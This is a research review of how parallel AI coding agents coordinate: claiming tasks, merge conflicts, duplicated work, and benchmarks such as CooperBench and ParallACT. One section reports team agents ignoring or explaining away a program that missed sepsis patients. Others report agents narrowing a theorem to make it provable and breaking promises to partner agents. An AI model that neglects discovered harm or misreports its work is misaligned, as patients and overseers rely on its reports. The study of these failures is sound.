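The scheme worked as long as there were enough separate problems. At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to get a different open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis, to compile. A record of claims can't help much when every agent hits the same failure and has nothing else to work on. This happened with the Linux kernel, which was a single enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

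Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler that he could assume was correct. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files that the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the agent could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. For example, if the new compiler handles 64 files and one of them causes the failure, giving half of the suspects to GCC each time identifies the file in six rounds, since 2⁶ = 64. Agents with different random selections would probably find different faulty files, so they could work on separate bugs in parallel. Some failures occurred only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required another search method.

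Late in the project, new features began to break existing ones. Carlini responded with stricter automatic tests to keep new commits from breaking working code, whereas Cursor had relaxed its rule. The difference in scale may explain this, because 16 agents lose less time than several hundred when commits have to wait for tests. The rules also seem to have delayed different agents, since a test for newly broken features stops the agent that broke them, while Cursor's rule also stopped workers that had come across another agent's error. Even with the tests, Carlini reports that fixes and new features still frequently broke older functions when he tried to push the compiler further.

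The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, although on one of them it relies on GCC for part of the startup code. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code and, in a passage that Willison quotes, compared it to a competent textbook implementation. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models, and Opus 4.5 could not produce a compiler that handled large programs. That comparison shows that the models improved. Measuring what the other 15 agents contributed would have required a run with one agent and the same budget.

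### Cognition's argument about unstated decisions

In June 2025, before either project, Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". He argued that every action an agent takes contains unstated decisions, and that parallel agents will make incompatible ones. In his example, as *Cognition / Devin* summarises it, subagents build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which the player steers a bird past obstacles. One subagent builds a background in the style of Super Mario Bros., another builds a bird that doesn't look as if it belongs in a game, and the orchestrator has to combine the results of both misunderstandings.

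Sending both subagents the user's original request does not solve this, because the orchestrator may have read files, used tools and settled details that affect each part before it delegates. Yan therefore wanted subagents to see everything the main agent had seen and done. Even then, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) explains, subagents that run in parallel can't see the decisions the others are making. Their work may clash in style, call the same services in different ways or duplicate code. The confusion over cents and dollars in the online shop was a conflict of this kind.

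Cursor and Carlini both let many agents write one program in parallel, and both got large programs that mostly work. This counts against a general rule that parallel writing fails. But other people had already made many of the important decisions about a browser or a C compiler. The C language defines what an `if` statement does, for example, and a compiler that gets it wrong fails the test suite. The two projects are therefore little evidence about jobs in which subagents have to invent conventions as they go, such as how the background of a game should look, which no test suite specifies.

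The runs also showed signs of the trouble Yan predicted. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticise and improve the overall design. Cursor's first browser had a structure that could not grow into a full browser, and its agents used outside libraries that Lin had wanted them to avoid. Naming the forbidden libraries in a later run solved that problem. These examples are weak evidence about parallel work in particular, because a single agent with the same vague instructions might have made the same choices. Carlini says that language models often rewrite functions that already exist.

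Cursor's final design conflicts more directly with Yan's advice about context. Its workers have no information about the larger system, and Lin credits this narrow focus with helping them finish their tasks. The planners keep track of the whole system and use the workers' reports to detect departures from the plan. Clear tasks and reports may therefore substitute for some shared context. Neither company has published a test comparing the same workers on the same tasks with and without the full history.

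Cognition revised its position in April 2026, saying that the field had changed. Its announcement, which traeai reproduces, links to a new article by Yan, "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". Cognition says that a "narrower class" of systems now works, in which several agents contribute intelligence but writes stay single-threaded (only one agent at a time makes changes). For example, a second agent can review code without editing it. According to ZenML's *Multi-agent systems in production code generation and review at scale*, Cognition's review agent finds an average of two bugs per *pull request* (a proposed set of changes to a repository), 58% of them severe.

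Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), published a month before Yan's article, goes further and describes a main Devin that splits a large task among other Devins, each with its own virtual machine, then resolves any conflicts and combines the results. This is compatible with single-threaded writing if each copy of the code has one writer and only the coordinator merges the copies. It still differs greatly from the approach in "Don't Build Multi-Agents", and it gives the coordinator the job of integrating everyone's work, which became a bottleneck at Cursor. That bottleneck may not matter with a few Devins instead of hundreds of workers.

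### An orchestrator that kept its subagents apart

In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) had an orchestrator and subagents translate a long proof from quantum physics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The orchestrator typically started three to five subagents at a time and gave each a separate set of files to edit. When they finished, it merged their changes and checked the whole project.

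Lu and colleagues say they neither enforced nor suggested this way of working. The orchestrator's prompt did tell it to delegate independent parts of the proof simultaneously, but did not mention separate files. This suggests that a capable model may choose sensible boundaries by itself, at least in a project already divided into hundreds of files. However, nothing prevented a subagent from editing a file outside its set. Lu and colleagues also did not compare this arrangement with one in which the sets overlapped, so they can't say how many conflicts it avoided.

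Giving each subagent separate files to edit also satisfies only part of the UT Austin test for independent tasks, because one subagent could still change a definition that another was reading. The final check of the whole project catches many of these conflicts, since Lean rejects a proof that no longer fits the definitions it uses.

The team took several steps to avoid duplicated work. They prompted the orchestrator to search Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, before assigning a proof. Often a cheaper subagent searched and wrote a memo, which the orchestrator gave to a more expensive subagent that wrote the proof. All the agents could consult about 450 shared notes on what had worked and what had failed. Lu and colleagues say that without these notes, agents would have explored each dead end again.

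Coordination was expensive, with the orchestrator accounting for 43% of the recorded cost of $20,206 and proof writing for 37%. An orchestrator call cost $40 on average, compared with $8 for a proof writer call, because the orchestrator had to keep so much material in its context.

The most damaging mistake was a bad decision that all the agents shared, not a conflict between them. Early on, the agents added an assumption that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a much smaller class of cases. Lean accepted the result because the narrower theorem was true, and the agents built many further results on it before a human reviewer noticed. Better communication between the agents would only have spread the mistake faster. Correcting it required a person who knew which theorem the project was supposed to prove.

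### Problems that belong to nobody

Strict boundaries can also leave nobody responsible for the whole program. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an experiment. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coders, which all ran the same Claude model and worked in one shared folder but could not message each other. The control was a single agent doing the same job. The researchers ran each combination of model and arrangement about 30 times.

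One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people to reach 95%. Even with perfect choices, the average would be $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

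With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. The teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data. When an agent on a team noticed that the program was missing sick patients, it was less likely than a single agent to try to fix the problem and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

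Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and they estimated how much of the gap it explains. They first calculated how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, allowing for differences between models. They then repeated the calculation while also accounting for whether any agent had tested the complete program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. An advantage that comes from these three behaviours should shrink in the second calculation. The numbers are percentage points:

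| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage left after accounting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the eight coders was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and allowed to change any file. Having a safety lead reliably helped only when the manager also wrote a document at the start setting out the safety requirements. The document seems to have worked differently from the lead, by making each coder more cautious about its own part. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

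The behaviours were not assigned at random, so the second calculation can't prove that they caused the gap. The model that labelled the transcripts was also given each run's result beforehand, which might have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On a second job, a news recommender, the gap was smaller, between 3 and 17 points. The three behaviours consistently explained part of that gap only with Opus 4.7.

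The experiment qualifies two of the builders' conclusions, although it did not measure overwritten edits or duplicated work. Lin found that agents of equal rank avoided responsibility and that a hierarchy solved this. Srinivasan and colleagues' team of agents had a manager, but problems with the whole program still went unfixed. Giving each subagent separate files worked well in the Lean project, but one agent may need to be allowed to test the combined result and repair any part of it.

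### Claiming tasks in current products

Willison (2026) noted that by March 2026 most of the main coding agents supported subagents. The shared task list in Claude Code's agent teams resembles the one Cursor abandoned, but locking is built into claiming a task, so an agent is less likely to leave the lock in place by mistake. In *Claude Code Swarms*, Osmani explains that the list also records which tasks depend on others. He warns that teams work only when the tasks are well defined, such as five specified parts of a web service, and that asking a team to "build me an app" wastes tokens.

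Third-party notes on SkillsMP recommend five or six self-contained tasks per teammate. They also describe a mode that limits the lead to coordination tools, for leads that start doing the tasks themselves, as Cursor's continuous executor did. Anthropic still labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default.

OpenAI's products rely more on the instructions. The newer documentation says that a good request for subagents explains how to divide the work, whether to wait for all of them to finish, and what each should return. At the highest setting, Ultra, ChatGPT can delegate suitable work without being asked. At other settings, users have to ask for parallel subagents, which gives them a chance to consider whether the job needs any.

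## Traces of conflict in run logs and pull requests

Outsiders can study some of what agents do without relying on reports from the people who built them. GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, keeps a public history of the changes that agents propose, and some researchers publish detailed logs of their agents' runs. Few of these records come from subagents known to share an orchestrator, so most are only indirect evidence about such subagents.

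### Pull requests that are open at the same time

In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents submitted to 2,807 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. They found that 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written pull request in the same repository.

Of the 580,913 pairs of pull requests that were open together, only 0.5% involved two different products, such as OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Same-product pairs would result if one developer gave Codex five tasks in one morning, or if five developers each gave it one. The data don't show whether a person or an orchestrator planned the tasks together.

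Two pull requests can also be open at once even though the agents worked at different times. An agent may finish in ten minutes, and its pull request may then wait a week for review. Another agent that starts during that week won't have the first agent's changes, so the two can still conflict. The 79.4% therefore measures how often agents had an opportunity to conflict. Only 40.2% of repositories had any overlap, and the ten busiest accounted for 91.4% of the pairs.

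Xu and colleagues used Git to merge a sample of the pairs to see how many really conflict. They took one same-product pair from each of 625 repositories and one cross-product pair from each of the 122 repositories that had any. Of the 747 pairs, 716 were still usable. Git reported a merge conflict in 19.8% of the same-product pairs (119 of 601) and 41.7% of the cross-product pairs (48 of 115).

Most of the conflicts were competing edits to the same part of a file, but in 26.8%, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted. In another 15.1%, both agents had created a file with the same name but different contents, which may be a sign of duplicated work.

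### Why the gap between products may not be real

The same three researchers concluded in a second paper that their data do not establish that different products work together badly, although the two rates suggest it (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, October 2026, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*). Repositories that attract several products may be busier, and would then have more conflicts whichever agents wrote the code.

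Subramanian and colleagues therefore looked at the 60 repositories that had a usable pair of each kind. In these, 43.3% of the cross-product pairs conflicted, compared with 28.3% of the same-product pairs. Only the cross-product pair conflicted in 15 repositories, only the same-product pair conflicted in 6, and both pairs had the same outcome in the other 39. If both kinds were equally likely to conflict, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 would occur 7.8% of the time (*p* = 0.078), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The difference could be real, but 60 repositories are too few to be confident.

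Some products conflict more than others even among their own pull requests, so the gap also depends on which products are paired. From each product's rate with itself, the researchers calculated an expected conflict rate of 37.4% for the cross-product pairs. Mixing products could therefore account for only about four points of the 22-point gap.

Neither rate describes agent pull requests in general. The researchers deliberately included every repository with cross-product pairs, so these pairs make up 16.1% of the usable sample, compared with 0.5% of all overlapping pairs. They also took one pair of each kind per repository, which gives a project with two agent pull requests as much weight as one with thousands.

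Some of the conflicts came from changes the agents' branches had inherited. In 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two agents had not edited any of the same files. Suppose that in the online shop one agent starts on Monday and edits `pricing.py`. On Tuesday a person changes the same lines in the main version. On Wednesday a second agent starts from that version and edits only `checkout.py`. Its copy contains Tuesday's change, so merging the two agents' copies produces a conflict in `pricing.py`. The researchers tried to apply only the agents' own edits to a common starting version. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. Inherited changes therefore caused at least 48 of the 167 conflicts in the sample (about 29%). An orchestrator can avoid this problem by starting all its subagents from the same version.

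An outdated branch can also conflict with the main version. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 agent pull requests that were still open or had closed without a merge, and 27.67% conflicted with the branch they were meant to join. The dataset excludes pull requests that people merged, so this is not the rate for all agent pull requests. The conflicting change may have come from a person rather than another agent. In the group of pull requests with a median of two changed lines, 9.9% conflicted, compared with nearly 30% in the group with a median of 25. This favours small tasks, although dividing work into more tasks also creates more pairs that can conflict.

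### Duplicated pull requests

Merge conflicts are a poor measure of duplicated work. In a larger dataset, Subramanian and colleagues found 6,945 pairs of pull requests with nearly identical titles, and 79.6% of the pairs had no edited file in common. Titles such as "Fix failing tests" can describe different jobs, so not all of these pairs are duplicates. But two agents can do the same job in different files, as the shop's subagents did with their rounding helpers.

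The pull request discussions give better evidence. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, sampled 600 rejected agent pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible. In 142 of them, the project's maintainers pointed to another pull request that already did the work. Only a lack of meaningful human review was more common, with 228 cases. A person may have written the other pull request, so the 142 are not all cases of agents duplicating each other. In one example, the maintainers had combined several changes into a larger one.

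### Delaying work that might overlap

Subramanian and colleagues also tested a way to prevent overlaps. They replayed the history of 97 repositories with 19,397 pull requests in a simulation. Before each piece of work started, a program called a gate predicted whether it would touch the same files as work already in progress, using only information available at the time. If the risk was too high, the gate delayed the start. The table gives the median result across repositories:

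| Policy | File overlaps removed | Increase in total time |
|---|---|---|
| One pull request at a time | 100% | 167.3% |
| Trained gate | 91.7% | 65.0% |
| Gate with perfect knowledge of future overlaps | 100% | 33.4% |

A ten-day project would take about 16.5 days with the trained gate and almost 27 with one pull request at a time. The gate's predictions were mediocre. Given one pair that overlapped and one that did not, it would assign the higher risk to the overlapping pair about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It probably removed so many overlaps because the researchers set it to delay work even when the predicted risk was fairly low.

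Many of the delays may also have been unnecessary. In the researchers' larger dataset, a third of the overlapping pairs shared only documentation, configuration and similar files, and sharing a file doesn't necessarily cause a conflict. The simulation also kept each task's duration and files from the real history, but an agent that started later might have written different code.

To find merge conflicts rather than prevent them, the researchers recommend trial merges, a much simpler method. A trial merge took a median of 0.02 seconds on a local machine, so a team can test every pair. It finds a conflict only after both agents have done the work.

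### Four agents with shared notes

A pull request contains an agent's finished work. A run log can also show what the agent knew when it started, which helps explain why two agents did the same thing. The most detailed example comes from *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system of the same name for problems where a solution can keep improving, such as making a program faster. Its agents have equal rank and choose their own experiments. Each works in its own worktree, and all share a record of past attempts, notes and reusable tools. They coordinate mostly through this record instead of sending messages. Because agents can fail to consult or update the record, CORAL periodically reminds them to reflect on their work and write notes.

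On three difficult tasks, four agents with a shared record did better than the best of four separate runs. On one of these tasks, speeding up a program for a simulated processor, 36% of attempts built on another agent's code, and 17% of those attempts led to an improvement, compared with 9% of all attempts.

The agents may still have overlapped more than Qu and colleagues suggest. The researchers compared the keywords in the titles of the agents' attempts on the processor task. For each pair of agents, they divided the number of keywords both had used by the number that either had used, and the average was 0.43. At that ratio, an agent shared around 60% of its keywords with any one teammate. For example, two agents that use 100 keywords each and share 60 have a ratio of 60/140, or 0.43. The researchers instead concluded that more than half of each agent's keywords were unique to it. Similar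 titles don't prove that the work was the same, but the ratio is weak evidence of variety.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, ran CORAL on longer jobs and traced two cases of duplication in one log. Four agents using GPT-5.5 had to rewrite libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language, and made 290 attempts. Part of the job concerned prefixes, which XML files use as abbreviations for longer names. If the prefixes `a` and `b` stand for the same name, then `a:id` and `b:id` are the same attribute, and the library should reject an element that contains both. Two of the agents, A and B, made these attempts:

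| Time since start | Agent | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h 43 min | A | Reject prefixes that the file has not declared | 8.42 |
| 2 h 49 min | A | Reject duplicates such as `a:id` and `b:id` | 8.74 |
| 2 h 51 min | B | Reject the same duplicates | 8.74 |
| 2 h 59 min | A | Check the use of XML's reserved prefixes | 9.79 |
| 3 h 2 min | B | Check the same reserved prefixes | 9.79 |

Both agents started the duplicate check from A's earlier version and wrote nearly identical code. B read the list of attempts at the beginning of its session, before A submitted its work, and did not read it again. The list covered only completed attempts, so rereading it would have helped only in the last two minutes.

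Both agents then noticed the duplication, and both chose the reserved prefixes as their next task. This time B posted a note claiming the task and wrote that it wanted to keep its teammates from duplicating the work. A had last checked for such notes before B posted the claim, so it did the task too and submitted its version first.

B's note did not prevent the duplication because A was relying on an earlier read of the record, and nothing made A reread it before starting. Carlini's compiler agents also claimed tasks in files, but Git rejected a second claim to the same task. CORAL had no such check, and more frequent reminders would only have shortened the period in which A could miss the note. Sharing results may have made the second overlap more likely, since two copies of the same model saw the same results and drew the same conclusion about what to do next.

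CORAL marked both of B's redundant attempts as improvements because it compared each one with the version B had started from instead of with the best version so far. Anyone who counted improvements in the log would therefore have counted the duplicates as progress.

In a second CORAL log, from a job to write a compiler for Lua, a shared note was useful but also led to repeated work. One agent had added a text-formatting feature that later disappeared when a version without it took the lead. More than two hours after that agent wrote its note, another agent read it, rebuilt the feature and set a new best score. Two more agents then restored the feature to their own versions, but neither version beat that score.

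### Assigning each agent a direction

Zhang and colleagues concluded that sharing findings is not enough to determine which agent should try what. In their system, an orchestrator called the Advisor gives each subagent, or Worker, a specific experiment. The Advisor starts every round with a fresh context containing a summary of the results so far. Each Worker receives its assignment, its current code and feedback on its last attempt, but can't see the other Workers' code.

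To test the assignments, the researchers saved the state of a run at two points and continued from each with and without them. In the runs without assignments, the Advisor still wrote its proposals, but the software withheld them from the Workers. Each number is the average of three continuations, all with the same token budget:

| Task and tokens already used | Score at the start | With assignments | Without assignments |
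|---|---|---|---|
| Processor task, 100 million (lower is better) | 1218 | 1192.3 | 1195.0 |
| Processor task, 200 million (lower is better) | 1197 | 1170.0 | 1182.3 |
| XML library, 70 million (higher is better) | 16.12 | 18.78 | 16.54 |
| XML library, 140 million (higher is better) | 17.69 | 20.13 | 18.85 |

On the XML library, the Workers made two to six times as much progress with assignments as without them, and the differences were large compared with the variation between runs. The evidence from the processor task is weaker because the differences there were about as large as the variation between runs.

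Duplicated work may be one reason, judging from the XML logs. In one round, the Advisor proposed three different tasks, but the Workers didn't have its instructions, and all three wrote code to decode symbols such as `&amp;`. None of them improved the score. Similar overlaps occurred in both of the other runs without assignments. The researchers did not count how often this happened, so they can't say how much of the lost progress was due to duplication.

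The Workers without assignments also had no shared notes, so they had almost no coordination, and this experiment doesn't compare assignments with CORAL's approach. Letting Workers with assignments read the whole history and each other's current code lowered average progress at all four starting points. On the complete XML job, the new system scored 31.33 and CORAL scored 12.08 with the same number of tokens, but each system ran only once, and they differ in other ways, including the new system's use of fresh contexts.

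The Advisor accounted for at most 2.3% of the model cost in the runs that Zhang and colleagues analysed, compared with 43% for the orchestrator in the Lean project. The Advisor's fresh contexts probably explain part of the difference, but the Lean orchestrator also had more to do.

### Misalignment between agents in older systems

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, classified failures in 1,642 run records from seven multi-agent systems. They attributed 32.3% of the failures to misalignment between agents, and 36.9% of the failures in a subset of 210 records.

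The category covers much more than conflicting edits. Its largest part, at 13.2% of all failures, is agents acting against their own reasoning. It also includes agents that failed to ask for clarification or ignored what another agent had told them. The study counts needless repetition of completed steps under system design instead. It is mainly of historical interest because it used models such as GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current ones, and because agents in several of the systems took turns instead of working in parallel.

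### What the records leave out

An agent that notices it is duplicating someone's work and stops may never open a pull request. If it does open one, a maintainer may close it without explanation. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests and found no visible reason for rejecting 117 of them. Some of these could be duplicates, as could some of the 228 pull requests that Ehsani and colleagues found had no meaningful review.

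A commit history also omits most refused claims. If a lock blocks an agent from a task and the agent chooses another, the final history may look exactly as it would if no two agents had tried to claim the same task. Similarly, if the system rejects an outdated edit and the agent redoes it, the history may show no sign of the rejection. Measuring how often a lock prevents a collision, or how much delay it causes, requires a log of the refusals.

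Semantic conflicts are the most serious omission, because a trial merge can't detect them. Even a project's past test results cover only the combinations of changes that somebody tried. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BulkPR-Bench*, therefore wrote 581 new pull requests for copies of 18 real repositories and ran selected combinations to see which worked together. Some combinations passed the public tests but failed hidden safety checks.

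Six models then had to decide which pull requests to merge and in what order. On a score for handling related pull requests correctly, the best model reached 66.6%, compared with 53.1% for the best simple procedure, which considered pull requests one at a time and relied on the public tests. Only 8 of 324 model runs handled an entire queue perfectly. The results show that an orchestrator can end up with a broken program even when its subagents' merged work passes every available test. They don't show how common semantic conflicts are in practice, because Xiong and colleagues chose the mix of conflicts.

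## Experiments with two coding agents on overlapping tasks

The benchmarks CooperBench and ParallACT compare two coding agents with one agent doing the same work, a comparison that logs and pull requests can't provide. Each benchmark takes two programming tasks that involve the same code. Either one agent does both, or two agents do one each at the same time, and the researchers test whether the resulting program meets both sets of requirements. In most of these experiments the two agents have equal rank and nobody has planned their work, so the results apply only indirectly to subagents. A few runs included a lead agent or an orchestrator, and most of those went considerably better.

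### CooperBench

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built *CooperBench* from 34 pull requests in 12 open-source projects. For each pull request, they wrote a set of 2 to 12 features that a programmer could add to the same version of the code. They also wrote a version containing every feature in the set, which proves that the features are compatible. Each of the 652 tasks pairs two features from the same set. The features average only 52 changed lines, but the researchers' own solutions to the two features conflict in 77.3% of the tasks.

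Each agent sees only its own feature and works on a separate machine with its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next step. The instructions tell both agents that someone will merge their work, that they must prevent merge conflicts, and that they should tell each other which lines they plan to edit.

Software then combines the two versions. It tries an ordinary Git merge first. If the result fails, it keeps both sides' lines wherever they conflict, and as a last resort it has a small language model tidy up the conflicts. A pair passes only if the merged program passes the tests for both features. These are the results for the five models:

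| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 27% |

The paper gives the gap as 30% in one place and around 50% in another. The larger figure is for the three strongest models, which on average lost about half their successes when two agents shared the work. The smaller one is supposed to be the average for all the models, but it doesn't match the counts. Together, the five models succeeded 1,039 times with one agent and 558 times with two, a loss of 46%. Adjusting for task difficulty gives 41%. In the version presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues changed the wording to "at least 30%", which is correct but cautious.

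The conference version also shows that the tasks can be shared. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents. Even on tasks where each agent could complete its own feature alone, the best models failed about half the time when paired.

In a small test with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds a feature that has to work. If each feature independently had an 83% chance of working, two would both work 69% of the time and four would all work 47% of the time. The observed 30% is well below 47%, so the extra agents probably also interfered with each other.

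### Why messages reduced conflicts but not failures

Some models spent as much as a fifth of their steps on messages. To test whether the messages helped, Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without the message tool. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5's success rate was 13.9% without messages and 20.4% with them. After the other two merging methods, it was 27.9% with or without messages. The average for all five models was 17.6% without messages and 17.1% with them.

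The messages prevented merge conflicts, but most of the conflicts that mattered for the score could be fixed afterwards by software that kept both agents' lines. The remaining failures had other causes. Khatua and colleagues found that agents discussed where to edit much more than what to write.

In one case, two agents worked on `groupby`, a function in the Jinja2 template engine that sorts a list into groups, such as users by city. One agent had to add an option called `case_sensitive`, off by default, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as different groups. The other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. They exchanged ten messages containing more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. To avoid a conflict, the second agent included both options in its version, but it reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy,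 and the task failed.

Conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs in which an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% of other runs. The difference appeared at nearly every level of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that early plans prevent conflicts.

Agents also ignored clear messages. The researchers read 50 failed runs and attributed 42% of them to an agent acting as if its partner were not doing what it had said it would do. Another 32% involved broken promises, and 26% involved poor communication, such as unanswered questions. In one run, an agent was adding a text format for a type of identifier called a GUID and warned its partner that adding the same format would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, including the GUID format. Both agents wrote the format, and the merged program kept the partner's version, which was wrong.

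According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), the researchers believe that better prompts won't solve the problem and that developers will have to train models to collaborate. But tests of newer models suggest that organising the agents differently can also help.

### Newer models and a lead agent

The models in the original study date from 2025. CooperBench's *coordination full dataset* (2026), published in May, gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In these runs the agents could share code, and some pairs consisted of a lead and a member. The lead wrote one feature while the member wrote the other, then combined the two and reran the tests:

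| Arrangement | Passed | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal agents sharing code through Git | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member with a task list and shared notes | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| The same, without a formal coordination protocol | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

Pairs with a lead and a member had merge conflicts more often than pairs of equal agents (79% compared with 56%). They still passed more often because the lead resolved most of the conflicts, whereas the equal agents had nobody to do this. In 32% of the equal pairs, the agents pulled in each other's changes and so submitted identical code, which contained only one of the features.

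However, the team was slower than a single agent. The member typically finished after 2 minutes and 12 seconds, and the lead then spent about the same amount of time combining the work. The true difference is probably larger, since the single agent ran on a busier machine. Features of around 50 lines may be too small for parallel work to save time.

CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* used 50 of the pairs to test which parts of the arrangement mattered. The lead and member passed 31 pairs and a single agent passed 24. Two agents that could only send messages passed 13, about half as many as the single agent, much like the 2025 models. Without the task list, the team passed 20. Without the shared notes it passed 15, probably because the agents used the notes to share code. Removing the protocol raised the count to 35. Differences of three or four pairs could be chance, but the losses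 from removing the notes or the task list are larger.

Giving one agent authority over the other may not be necessary. *Relic* (2026) reports a system in which two equal agents running Claude Opus 4.6 passed 28 of 47 pairs. On the same pairs, an ordinary team of two passed 13 and a single agent passed 26. For the full benchmark, *Relic* counts 469 of the 652 pairs and excludes the rest as broken. This substantially raises the scores of the earlier systems, to 59% for equal agents sharing code and 74% for a lead and member without the protocol, but the gap between them remains.

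### ParallACT

CooperBench's agents always know that they have a partner. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also studied agents that were unaware of each other, in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In their hypothetical scenario, two developers share a codebase and give their agents different tasks without consulting each other. Subagents usually work for one person, so their orchestrator may notice an overlap that these developers would miss.

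The benchmark, ParallACT, contains 155 pairs of tasks from 11 open-source projects. The first task in each pair comes from SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of real programming problems. The researchers wrote the second task for 27 pairs and had GPT-5.6 Sol write it for the other 128, then checked every pair by hand.

In the 85 *contradictory* pairs, both tasks change the same code. Each task can be solved separately, and both can be solved together, but simply merging the two separate solutions fails. In one pair, from the server management tool Ansible, both tasks change the function `isidentifier`, which checks whether text is a valid variable name. The first task is to make the function apply the same rules in two versions of Python and reject names with non-English letters, such as `křížek`. The second is to add an option that accepts names joined by dots, such as `foo.bar`.

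The two agents worked without knowing about each other. The first rewrote the body of the function and left out the new option. The second added the option to the old body, which still accepted `křížek`. Each version passed its own tests, but Git reported a conflict and the other merging methods failed too. The correct solution uses the second agent's option and applies the first agent's rules to each part of the name. Claude Opus 4.8 found it when one agent did both tasks, and also when one agent started from the other's finished code. It failed in every setup where two agents worked in parallel, even when they could send messages.

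In the 70 *complementary* pairs, one task produces something that the other uses, and neither is enough alone. For example, Vuls looks up devices in databases of known security problems, using a standard name for each piece of hardware and software. In one pair, the first task is to produce the hardware name for a FortiSwitch, a type of network switch, and the second is to choose the software names according to the hardware.

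In this case, the second agent didn't know that anyone was producing the hardware name, so it wrote its own code to do so. This duplicated work caused the two agents' changes to conflict, and keeping both would have listed the hardware twice. When the agents knew only that somebody else was working on a related task, the combined program passed, even without messages.

The researchers discarded any pair whose tasks didn't interact in the intended way. ParallACT therefore measures how well agents handle a collision, and its failure rates don't predict how often collisions happen in ordinary projects.

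### What helped, and what it cost

Mediratta and colleagues compared several ways of organising the work. Parallel agents each had a separate copy of the code and were either unaware of each other, aware but unable to communicate, or able to send messages. In a stricter version of messaging, called synchronizing, agents had instructions to exchange plans before they started, after each significant change and before they finished. Other agents took turns, with the second starting from the first one's finished code. None of these arrangements included a check that rejects an outdated edit when an agent tries to save it.

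The table gives the percentage of pairs for which the final program satisfied both tasks. The number in brackets is the token cost relative to one agent doing both, with each output token counted as five new input tokens because output is more expensive. The open-weight columns average six combinations of coding software and models that anyone can download:

| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
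|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks | 62% (1.00) | 86% (1.00) | 60% (1.00) | 72% (1.00) |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% (1.58) | 77% (1.18) | 46% (0.66) | 59% (0.55) |
| One agent, then the other | 54% (1.18) | 77% (1.12) | 60% (1.06) | 71% (0.96) |
| Parallel, unaware | 16% (1.17) | 57% (1.14) | 19% (1.02) | 53% (1.05) |
| Parallel, aware | 26% (1.14) | 60% (1.21) | 19% (0.99) | 58% (1.04) |
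| Parallel, messaging | 20% (1.42) | 63% (1.43) | 24% (1.30) | 66% (1.18) |
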